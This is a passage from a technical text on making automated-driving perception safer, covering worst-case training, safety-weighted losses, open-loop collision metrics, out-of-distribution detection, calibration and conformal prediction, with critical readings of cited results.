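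A high loss can mean that the label is wrong. If the detector finds a child whom the annotator overlooked, its correct answer gets a high loss. Training for the worst case then pushes the network even harder to ignore the child. In the example with 100 losses, the single loss of 10 contributes 36 per cent of the ordinary average but 53 per cent of the CVaR. Averaging losses within groups reduces this problem because one bad label has less effect on a group's average, but it doesn't help much if the group has only eight images. A team can also check the labels of the examples with the highest losses by hand, which is worth doing whichever training method it uses.

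A high loss also doesn't imply serious harm. The pedestrian in the car's lane and the one behind the fence had the same loss, so CVaR gives neither of them priority. Even group DRO with near and far pedestrians as groups could make matters worse. Distant people are usually harder to detect, and if their loss were higher, group DRO would shift weight to them from nearby people, who are in more immediate danger. Developers can prevent this by multiplying each group's loss by an estimate of the harm. If the factor is 1 for near pedestrians and 0.01 for far ones, the far group gains weight only when its loss is more than 100 times as high. However, this requires the kind of estimate that DRO seemed to avoid.

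Group DRO also ignores exposure, since a group's loss doesn't depend on how often the car meets that group. It therefore doesn't minimise total harm, but it does protect small groups from bearing most of the risk. If wheelchair users near the car are a separate group, group DRO would reject detector D, which misses all of them, even though D's total harm is lower than A's.

### Who defines the groups?

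Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the images the network processes in use. Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network's predictions. They obtained usable labels for only five of their nine dataset versions, and only with extensive manual work. On one version of the cancer task, worst-group accuracy was 38.6 per cent with the inferred labels, 42.1 per cent with no correction, and 75.6 per cent with correct labels.

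Driving data are easier to group in some respects, because recordings usually come with a time, place and camera type. Hu and colleagues suggest using such information, reasoning that future changes are likely to affect data collected in the same situation in the same way. If the source of the data is known, there may also be a simpler remedy than DRO. In experiments on text, Tan and colleagues found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was a strong baseline.

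The recording's metadata does not indicate whether someone is using a wheelchair or stepping out from behind a van, so people or software have to add those labels. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes produce 1,024 groups, many of which will contain few images or none.

Even when groups are labelled correctly, their data may change between training and use. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving each group its own set of possible distributions. The algorithm first alters each training example to increase its loss, with a penalty for how far it moves the example. It then shifts weight towards the worst group and updates the model.

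They tested the method on census data from 47,621 people in six groups defined by race and income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, but the test data did not.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertain groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

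Most of the improvement comes from using groups at all. The further gain of 5 points is modest, given that the new method's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points over ten trials. The data are also tables of personal details, where small changes are a much simpler problem than the difference between a dry street and a wet one.

### How cautious should the set be?

A small set of possible weights may leave out conditions that the car will meet, while a large one trains the model for conditions that will never occur. Developers can't determine the right size using data from the training distribution. Wang, Faza and colleagues call the choice of possible weights subjective, because developers don't know the actual test distribution.

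Quantile risk minimisation tries to give this choice a clearer meaning. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) start from data collected in several domains, such as different cities. They minimise the level that a new domain's average loss will stay below with a chosen probability α, rather than the highest average loss among the domains. If α is 0.9, the aim is a low loss in nine cities out of ten. As α approaches 1, the method approaches training for the worst case.

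The average losses in the training cities cover only part of the possible range, so the method estimates the distribution by placing a small bell curve around each one and adding the curves together. This estimate extends beyond the highest loss observed. Eastwood and colleagues report that their algorithm outperformed leading alternatives on several standard benchmarks.

The method assumes that future cities come from the same distribution as the training cities, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to cities instead of images. It also needs many cities. Suppose a detector performs badly in a tenth of all cities. Ten cities chosen at random have a 35 per cent chance of including none of these, and it takes 29 cities to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A further problem for safety is that a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. If a detector has an error rate of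 2 per cent in nine of ten cities, its 90 per cent quantile is 2 per cent whether the rate in the tenth city is 3 per cent or 60 per cent. CVaR would include the tenth city's error rate.

### What a better worst group costs

Protecting the worst group often reduces average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.0 per cent with ERM and 93.5 per cent with group DRO at its best settings, so the overall error rate more than doubled. Sagawa and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy small.

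How much group DRO's extra errors matter depends on the harm each one does. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2 per cent of the training images. If they were the worst group for both methods, then per 1,000 images group DRO prevented about three errors on them and caused about 38 on other birds. If these were pedestrians, the exchange would reduce total harm only if missing someone in the rare group was at least 12 times as harmful as missing someone else. That is plausible for people directly in front of the car, but not for people in unusual clothes on the pavement.

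Konti and colleagues report higher average accuracy, but their average counts all six groups equally, even though one contains 64 per cent of the people and another 1 per cent. It can therefore rise even if the model makes more mistakes overall.

### Situations outside the data and the set

No method of this kind protects against a situation that is absent from both the data and the chosen set. CVaR and group DRO, like importance weighting, can only reweight examples the team has collected. Konti and colleagues' method can go slightly beyond the data by altering examples, but its penalty limits how far it can alter them. Quantile risk minimisation allows for a city with a higher loss than any in the training data, but it gives the network no examples from such a city.

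Eastwood and colleagues note that it is impossible to minimise the worst loss over all possible domains with data from only some of them, unless there are restrictions on how the domains can differ. Someone has to supply those restrictions, for example by assuming that future streets will be mixtures of the streets already recorded. Under that assumption, group DRO can prepare the network for the worst mixture, but not for snow in a city recorded only in summer.

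## Do safety-weighted losses and data make perception safer?

Reweighting and worst-case training both depend on an estimate of how much harm each error does. Three research groups have built such estimates into the training of perception networks. One worked on aircraft that must avoid each other, one on pedestrians near a car, and one on the boxes that a car's planner must steer around. Each reports an improvement in the measure it chose, but some measures are much closer to counting accidents than others.

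### The risk of a single perception error

The harm an error does depends on how the rest of the system reacts to it. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate this reaction instead of estimating it by hand. They start with a controller that works well when perception is perfect. If the true state is s and the network makes an error ε, the controller receives s + ε. Its action leads to a new state, in which the network may make another error, so judging the present error requires an assumption about future ones. They take this assumption from tests of an existing network or from expert knowledge.

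The risk function ρ(s, ε) is the cost to expect if the network makes the error ε in state s and its later errors follow the assumed pattern. The calculation works backwards from the final moment, when the cost is known. It keeps the whole distribution of costs, so the developer can use the average or, to be more cautious, the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Their simplest example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A network estimates its angle and speed from two consecutive camera images. Suppose that the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network reports 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way. If it reports 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Squared error penalises these two mistakes equally, so Corso and colleagues add the risk to the ordinary loss:

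L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the network's estimate, and λ sets how much the risk counts. Because the images are noisy, the network can't avoid all errors, but the added term pushes the remaining ones in the safer direction. Weighting the whole example could not do this, since it would multiply the penalty for both kinds of mistake by the same number.

The risk function can also determine which training data to collect. Each state gets the weight

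w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error. The subtraction matters most when an accident is already unavoidable. The risk is then very high, but it is just as high with perfect perception, so the weight is close to zero and training effort goes elsewhere. The invented costs below show how this works for an aircraft that has to detect another one on a collision course.

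| Time until the aircraft meet | Cost if detected in this image | Cost if missed in this image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 seconds | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| 1 second | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The most valuable training images are those taken when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision. A missed detection 40 seconds before the collision does little harm because the camera will deliver many more images in time, and one second before it, no manoeuvre can help.

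### From a pendulum to 1,000 aircraft encounters

Corso and colleagues measured how long the pendulum stayed within 45 degrees of upright, up to a maximum of 500 steps. With 10,000 training examples, adding the risk term raised the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the mean from 152 steps to the maximum of 500.

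Both results are averages over five trials, but each comes from the best of five settings for how cautious the risk function is. The other settings gave between 391 and 489 steps for the loss, and between 273 and 438 for the data. The smallest of these gains, from 152 to 273, could be due to chance, given how much the trials varied. The most cautious setting did worst in both tests. If the calculation assumes the worst possible sequence of future errors, the pendulum may fall from every state whatever the network reports now, so accuracy no longer seems to matter in any state.

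The aircraft test is more realistic. A YOLOv5 detector has to find a second aircraft in images from a camera on the first. After a detection, the first aircraft interrogates the other to get its position and motion, and a controller orders a climb or a descent if necessary. The researchers trained three detectors with each method, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if neither aircraft reacted.

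| Training | Near collisions compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Images chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Precision and recall were measured on 1,000 separate images, with the other aircraft at random positions in the field of view. All four kinds of detector missed about 60 per cent of the aircraft in these images, so recall alone gave no reason to prefer any of them, even though the safer detectors found more of the aircraft that mattered for safety.

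However, some of the 33 per cent improvement may have come from training images that looked more like the test, rather than from the risk weights. For the risk-driven images, the researchers drew the aircraft's speeds and relative headings from the same ranges as in the test encounters, which were all close to head-on. In the baseline images, the other aircraft could point in any direction. The loss alone, which used the baseline images, gave a small gain, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A third set of images, with head-on aircraft but no risk weights, would have separated the two effects.

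The method would also be hard to transfer to a city street. Five numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, few enough for a computer to work through a grid of the possibilities in seconds. A street with twenty pedestrians needs far more. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current observation, which rules out the trackers that most automated cars use. And the risk function is specific to one controller, so engineers who change the controller must recalculate it.

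### Focal loss for pedestrians in danger

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, use a simpler estimate of danger and test it on real images. They start from focal loss, whose exponent γ, usually 2, sets how quickly an example loses influence as p, the probability given to the correct class, rises. They give each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1 and subtract it from the exponent:

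−α × (1 − p)^(γ − κ) × ln p

The factor α is a constant. Two-thirds of κ comes from the time to collision, calculated with reachable sets, and one-third from the distance to the car. They include distance because a slow car has a small reachable set, so a person right next to it can seem to be in no danger. Each part is 1 at a value of zero and falls along a parabola to 0 at a chosen maximum. The distance part, for example, is

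1 − (d / d_max)²

For a pedestrian with κ = 0, nothing changes. The next table shows what happens at κ = 1.

| Probability given to "pedestrian" | Factor at κ = 0 | Factor at κ = 1 | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The new loss gives the most extra weight to people the network already recognises and almost none to those it misses completely. If a pedestrian directly in front of the car has a score of 0.1, the loss increases that pedestrian's influence by only 11 per cent. It can raise an uncertain score above the detection threshold, but it does little for the kind of person the network has never learned to recognise.

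The researchers applied this loss to two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, using front-camera images from nuScenes. They counted a pedestrian within 20 metres as critical if the time to collision was below 1.7 seconds, roughly the time needed to brake from 30 mph, and as potentially critical if it was longer.

| | RetinaNet, focal loss | RetinaNet, new loss | FCOS, focal loss | FCOS, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
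| Recall, 159 critical pedestrians | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| Recall, 1,126 potentially critical | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| Recall, about 6,300 others | 0.441 | 0.433 | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| Precision, all pedestrians | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.316 | 0.322 |

With the new loss, RetinaNet found about 144 of the 159 critical pedestrians instead of 140, and FCOS found 151 instead of 146. These gains are too small to rule out chance. Even if the new loss had caused no new misses, the p-value would be 0.125 for a gain of four and 0.06 for a gain of five. This calculation also treats the 159 cases as independent, although some are probably the same person in successive images. Lyssenko and colleagues report one result for each combination of detector and loss, without repeated runs or error bars. Both detectors improved, which is mildly reassuring, but they were tested on the same 159 cases.

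However, RetinaNet missed about 50 more pedestrians in the non-critical group and FCOS missed about 30 more, so both detectors missed more people in total than before. A safety engineer would want this trade-off if the criticality scores are right, even though it lowers ordinary recall.

Changing the exponent equally for all pedestrians was less reliable than the new loss. With γ = 1, RetinaNet found 143 critical pedestrians, only one fewer than with the new loss, but FCOS found just 132. How the researchers measured danger seemed to matter less. When they based κ on distance alone, both detectors had the same recall on critical pedestrians as with the combined score, but lower precision (0.721 for RetinaNet and 0.291 for FCOS). With time to collision alone, RetinaNet found about two more critical pedestrians than with the combined score, and FCOS about four fewer.

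The result is in one respect more encouraging than it looks, because with FCOS, recall on critical pedestrians rose at every level of visibility, even for people who were largely hidden. Training with the new loss also lasted only about four epochs, short enough for the loss weights to keep much of their effect.

### Weighting the near side of an object

Intersection over union (IoU) doesn't distinguish a box that is a metre too far away from one that is a metre too near. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, propose a version that does, which they call ego-centric intersection over union. Every point of the real object gets the weight

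(distance from the car to the object's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α

so points nearer to the car than the centre count for more than 1 and those behind it for less. If P is the predicted box and G the true one, then

EC-IoU = weighted area of P ∩ G / (weighted area of G + area of P outside G)

The exponent α sets the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives the ordinary IoU. We can apply this to the 8-metre truck whose rear is 10 metres ahead, treating it as a line to keep the calculation short.

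| α | Box one metre too far away | Box one metre too near |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Developers can train with EC-IoU by adding 1 − EC-IoU to the loss. The score reaches 1 only if the predicted and true boxes match exactly, so a detector can't maximise it by placing every box directly in front of the car. Liao and colleagues had kept an accuracy term in an earlier safety-aware loss to prevent this. For distant objects, all the weights approach 1 and EC-IoU approaches IoU. EC-IoU doesn't make one object more important than another, and it has no direct effect on whether the detector finds a pedestrian at all.

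The first results on real images were mixed. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD, a camera-based detector, on KITTI and report the best of ten runs. They scored it by average precision, with EC-IoU in place of IoU. For cars, the score rose from 14.5 to 18.5, but fine-tuning with an ordinary IoU loss raised it to 18.0, so the ego-centric weights added only about an eighth of the improvement. For pedestrians, the score fell from 5.6 to 5.3. The researchers suspect that pedestrians were too small and too few, with 4,487 in the dataset against 28,742 cars.

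Liao and colleagues later ran a more careful test on nuScenes, averaging three runs for each method and giving the baseline the same amount of extra training. With α = 4, PGD's mAP rose from 46.9 to 47.6 and its safety-oriented score, NDS-USC, rose from 64.2 to 65.4. PETR, another camera-based detector, also improved on both measures. These gains are small, but the safer boxes did not reduce accuracy in this test.

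### A lower collision rate in SparseDrive

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) built SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, predicts their movements and plans the car's own path. They trained these parts together, so a change in the detection loss can affect the planned path. Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to SparseDrive's usual detection loss, changed nothing else, and averaged the results of ten training runs for each version.

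| | Usual loss | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Detection score (NDS) | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| EC-IoU of detected objects | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
| Tracking accuracy | 36.97% | 36.47% | 36.23% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30 per cent and the detection score by about one point. The stronger weighting gave the lower collision rate, as one would expect if the weights were responsible for the drop. But the usual loss contained no overlap term, so an ordinary IoU loss might have produced part of the benefit, as it did on KITTI.

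Liao and colleagues used the open-loop test from Sun and colleagues' original SparseDrive work, in which no real or simulated car follows the planned path. The network receives recorded images and plans the next three seconds, but the images that follow show where the human driver went. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) explains that software counts collisions by placing a box for the car at each point of the planned path and checking whether it overlaps the recorded box of another road user. Those road users never react to the car, and the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues name open-loop testing as a limitation.

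If the rate refers to all 6,019 validation frames, the drop from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent is only about two frames, from about seven to about five. Averaging over ten runs makes the figures steadier, but all the runs use the same frames from 150 short drives, and Liao and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed. Sun and colleagues had reported a rate of 0.08 per cent for the smaller version of the unmodified SparseDrive, whose detection score of 52.5 is almost the same as the new baseline's. The safety-weighted loss therefore brought the average to about the rate that Sun and colleagues had published without it. Differences in set-up or luck in training could explain this, and either could be as large as the effect of the loss.

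Collision rates of this kind can improve when perception gets worse. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) added artificial glare to the images given to VAD, another driving network. Its detection score fell from 45.5 to 41.7, but its collision rate fell too, from 0.33 to 0.26 per cent. With blank images it detected nothing, and the collision rate rose only to 0.54 per cent. One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, so a network that receives the car's speed can often continue as before. SparseDrive is less prone to this problem because it estimates the speed from images instead of receiving the measured value.

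A low collision rate can also hide other dangers. UniAD, another driving network, has a correction step that moves the planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced the rate of collisions with those users from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. Liao and colleagues don't report how often SparseDrive's paths cross the road edge.

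Researchers disagree about how much weight open-loop results deserve. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends them as fast and useful, and attributes the odd results to easy test scenes and narrow metrics. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats them as auxiliary indicators that can hide failures that appear in closed-loop tests, where the system's decisions change what it encounters next. The survey's position is more convincing for claims about collisions, because avoiding a collision usually depends on how both sides react. A closed-loop test of SparseDrive is feasible, since *SparseWorld* (2026) describes one for a different modification of the same network on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes.

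### Scoring the path instead of the perception error

Developers can also account for danger when the system chooses a path, without changing the detector's loss. Sun and colleagues' original SparseDrive network proposes several paths and gives a score of zero to any that would hit another road user's predicted position. This rescoring alone reduced the open-loop collision rate from 0.12 to 0.08 per cent, about as much as the EC-IoU loss did, and left the path almost as close to the human driver's as before.

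*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that estimates, for each possible path, the probability of avoiding contact with each road user at each future moment, then multiplies these probabilities to give a score. In a test on real recordings, adding this score raised the no-collision rating from 99.2 to 99.5 out of 100. The full system had 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. It also completed 42 per cent of the routes in Bench2Drive's closed-loop simulation, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the earlier systems listed. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the collision score contributed.

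A path score can't help with a pedestrian the detector has missed, because the score only accounts for detected road users. Its advantage over a training loss is that it uses the car's current speed and route rather than those in the recordings.

### What each method gave up

The three training methods differ in what they weight, and their results are not comparable as percentages.

| | Aircraft avoidance | Pedestrian detection | SparseDrive |
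|---|---|---|---|
| What gets more weight | Errors that lead the controller into danger | Pedestrians who are close in time or distance | The near side of each object |
| What the test counted | Near collisions in closed-loop simulation | Detections of critical pedestrians | Overlaps between planned paths and recorded road users |
| Best result | 37% fewer | 4 and 5 more out of 159 | 30% fewer |
| Training runs per version | 3 | 1 reported | 10 |
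| What got worse | No clear loss of precision or recall | Recall on distant pedestrians | Detection and tracking scores |

The aircraft test was the only one in which the system's decisions affected what its camera saw next. It produced the largest measured benefit and was also the furthest from road traffic. The results in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* can't be added to the comparison because they come from combining a weighted loss with crash videos.

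### False alarms and phantom braking

Training that penalises misses more heavily can simply make a detector report more objects. In a car, this may cause phantom braking, where the car brakes for something that isn't there. Corso and colleagues checked precision for this reason. It hardly changed, so their detectors had not become safer just by reporting more aircraft. But all the images in that check contained a second aircraft, and every test encounter required a manoeuvre, so the results don't show how often the system would react to an empty sky.

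The evidence for pedestrians is even thinner. A precision of 0.322 means that FCOS reported about two false pedestrians for every real one it found. A false pedestrian in the car's lane may cause an emergency stop, while one far from the road is harmless. Lyssenko and colleagues could not separate harmful false detections from harmless ones, because a false detection in a camera image has no measured position on the road, and they leave the question to future work. The distinction matters for the distance-only version, where RetinaNet's precision of 0.721, instead of 0.778, means about 39 false pedestrians for every 100 real ones, compared with 29.

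EC-IoU has a different drawback, because boxes that are too near can make a car drive too cautiously. The paths planned by the modified SparseDrive were on average only a centimetre further from the human driver's, which suggests that it did not plan much more cautiously than before. But the driving was mostly straight, so a few hard stops might barely have changed the average.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose a car meets one emergency in 10,000 hours of driving, and training its detector with a new loss raises the share of emergencies detected in time from 90 to 93 per cent but increases needless hard braking from once in 1,000 hours to once in 900. Over a million hours, the car detects three more emergencies in time and brakes needlessly 111 more times. The new loss therefore reduces total harm only if a missed emergency is more than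 about 37 times as harmful as a needless stop. That is likely in city traffic, where most needless stops hurt nobody. If emergencies were ten times as rare, the ratio would have to exceed about 370, and it would be much less clear whether the new loss reduced harm on a busy highway.

As with class weights, a fair test would compare the new detector with an ordinary one whose threshold is set to give the same number of false alarms, here counting only those in the car's path.

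False alarms can also cancel out the benefit of better recall, because developers may respond by making the car slower to react, as Uber did when it delayed braking by one second.

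## What can be done about inputs that the training data did not cover?

A loss function can give a pedestrian in the car's lane a weight of 100, but such weights apply only to recorded examples. Even very large samples lack many rare events, so training alone can't remove the safety risk from those events. Engineers also have to add measures that work while the car is driving, such as monitoring for unseen data, which Abrecht and colleagues mention.

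### Declining to answer

With the reject option, a model outputs a rejection when it can't give a reliable prediction, and typically a human operator examines the input instead. Varshney classes this as "safe fail", like an electrical fuse. Knowing when to reject is difficult. The usual rule is to reject inputs near the decision boundary, where the model's probability is close to 50 per cent. This is reasonable where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes really overlap. Where examples are sparse, the boundary may depend entirely on the model's inductive bias, and Varshney warns that an input's distance from the boundary is then fairly meaningless.

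The earlier classifier with two training examples, background at position 0 and a pedestrian at position 1, shows the problem. With the boundary at 0.5 and a steepness of 10, the probability of a pedestrian at position x is

1 / (1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5)))

The classifier's confidence is 0.993 at position 1. At position 3, far from both examples, it differs from 1 by about one part in 70 billion. The classifier is more confident at position 3 even though there is less evidence there, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would never reject this input.

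Varshney recommends sending every input with a rare combination of features to a person. A hospital can do that with an unusual scan, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second, so nobody has time to examine an image from its camera.

### Confidence scores and closed sets of classes

Most classifiers turn their raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

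The softmax probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". Suppose a network trained only on trucks and cars receives a picture of a dog and produces raw scores of 6 for "truck" and 1 for "car". The softmax probability of "truck" is then 99.3 per cent.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is no simple way to detect inputs that the training data did not cover. Softmax probabilities express uncertainty about which known class is right, not about whether the input belongs to any of them. A network can therefore give low confidence to a photograph of two known objects and high confidence to an object from no known class. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. With the usual confidence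 scores, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average.

Comparing the network's internal features for a new input with those for its training images can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distances to detect images of dogs. This worked barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

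### Measuring disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random seeds. If the networks disagree about an image, that suggests the training data did not settle the answer. The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is highest when all classes are equally probable:

U = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' H(p)

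If two networks both give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, U is zero because their predictions match, even though both indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, U is 0.37. But U is also zero if both give 0.9 to a kind of object that was absent from their training data, and networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistake.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software processes each image several times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods multiply the computation for each image, which *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes as a problem for on-board computers.

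Random seeds are a rather arbitrary source of disagreement between the networks in an ensemble. Wang, Faza and colleagues therefore train each network in their credal ensemble under a different assumption about how far future data may differ from the sample. Each network learns from the examples with the highest loss in each batch, and the share used ranges from half the batch to all of it, depending on the network. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities given by the networks form an interval. The measure of uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions that fit within all the intervals.

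One study of credal ensembles trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the uncertainty was higher for pictures from five other collections. Given a random familiar picture and a random unfamiliar one, the credal ensemble was more uncertain about the unfamiliar one 91 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 95 per cent for an ordinary deep ensemble. These are small pictures of single objects, which are much easier to judge than street scenes. In a more realistic test, the networks looked for cancer in tissue images from hospitals whose scanners were not in the training data. As the credal ensemble rejected more of the uncertain images, accuracy on the rest rose. With an older credal method, accuracy fell, so that method was rejecting the wrong images.

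More training data reduce uncertainty about a network's parameters, which can make that uncertainty less useful as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty of a simple classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew. The problem is serious for carmakers, who collect enormous amounts of data from ordinary driving.

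### Calibration in bad weather and new cities

A threshold on confidence also requires the scores to be calibrated. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured calibration for a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes. They sorted the detections into 25 groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct. The calibration error is the average difference, weighted by group size. They then repeated the test with ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow or changes in brightness.

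| Calibration error (percentage points) | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard correction for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Correction that allows for unfamiliar features | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The standard correction (isotonic regression) learns from separate labelled data how often boxes with a given score are right. It still helped on corrupted data, but its error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues proposed a method that also estimates how common a detection's internal features are among correct detections in the training data. This made little difference on corrupted data, but it reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

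Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were slightly worse calibrated than a single uncorrected detector. To combine their several sets of boxes, the software had to group boxes that seemed to show the same object, and it often merged the boxes of neighbouring traffic cones or barriers.

### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

All these methods assess boxes that the detector has already reported. An object without a box has no confidence score, and detectors learn to treat everything outside their classes as background.

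*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads detectors to overlook unfamiliar objects. Detectors trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, were shown everyday photographs that contained none of the training classes. Methods based on the detectors' outputs identified about 3 per cent of the unfamiliar objects, and methods based on internal features about 9 per cent. The detectors reported no box for most of the rest. Earlier evaluations missed this problem because they scored only the reported boxes. In one older test collection, a detector reported nothing in 59 per cent of the images, and those images did not affect its score. Most of the everyday photographs were not street scenes, and a lower confidence threshold would have produced more boxes, so the percentages may not apply to a car.

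*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on real pictures of unusual objects on roads. Its method, SynOE-OD, uses an image generator to insert objects such as animals and household items into street photographs, then trains a detector to find them as an additional class, "unfamiliar". The table shows the share of unfamiliar objects that each detector found. For the ordinary detector, a box of any class counts as finding the object. VOS, an earlier method, creates unfamiliar examples in the network's internal features instead of in the images.

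| Test set | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25% | 3% | 85% |
| LostAndFound | 29% | 17% | 65% |
| RoadAnomaly | 61% | 40% | 57% |

The gains on the first two sets were large, and accuracy on ordinary objects fell only from 42.2 to 40.6 mAP. But SynOE-OD still missed 15 to 43 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and made one to three false detections for each such object it found.

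Li and colleagues would expect a class for "unseen" objects to work only for objects that resemble its training examples. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. More encouragingly, Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate labels for the inserted objects mattered more than what the objects were. But their method did not beat the ordinary detector's recall on RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web and look least like the training images.

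### When detection is possible at all

The training sample contains no unfamiliar inputs, so a method for detecting them must rely on assumptions about where they lie. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method works for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. For example, if the two distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either.

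*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its examples, and nothing in the sample determines whether a gap belongs to the familiar region. Detection becomes possible if the familiar and unfamiliar regions are more than some known distance τ apart. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject all others. With enough examples, the accepted region covers nearly everything familiar. If the familiar region also has a limited size, the number of examples needed has a fixed upper limit.

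That limit can be enormous. Dividing a cube into cells a tenth as wide as the cube takes 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred dimensions, and a camera image has 6.2 million dimensions. In practice, the distances have to be measured between a network's internal features, so the problem of the cats and dogs arises again.

These theorems suggest that very different inputs should be the easiest to detect. Montoya and colleagues found the opposite for object detectors, because the detectors were least likely to draw any box around the least familiar objects.

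### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't try to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It uses labelled data to bound how often an answer is wrong, however good or bad the network is:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the network's output fits the label, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
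3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the team will accept.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

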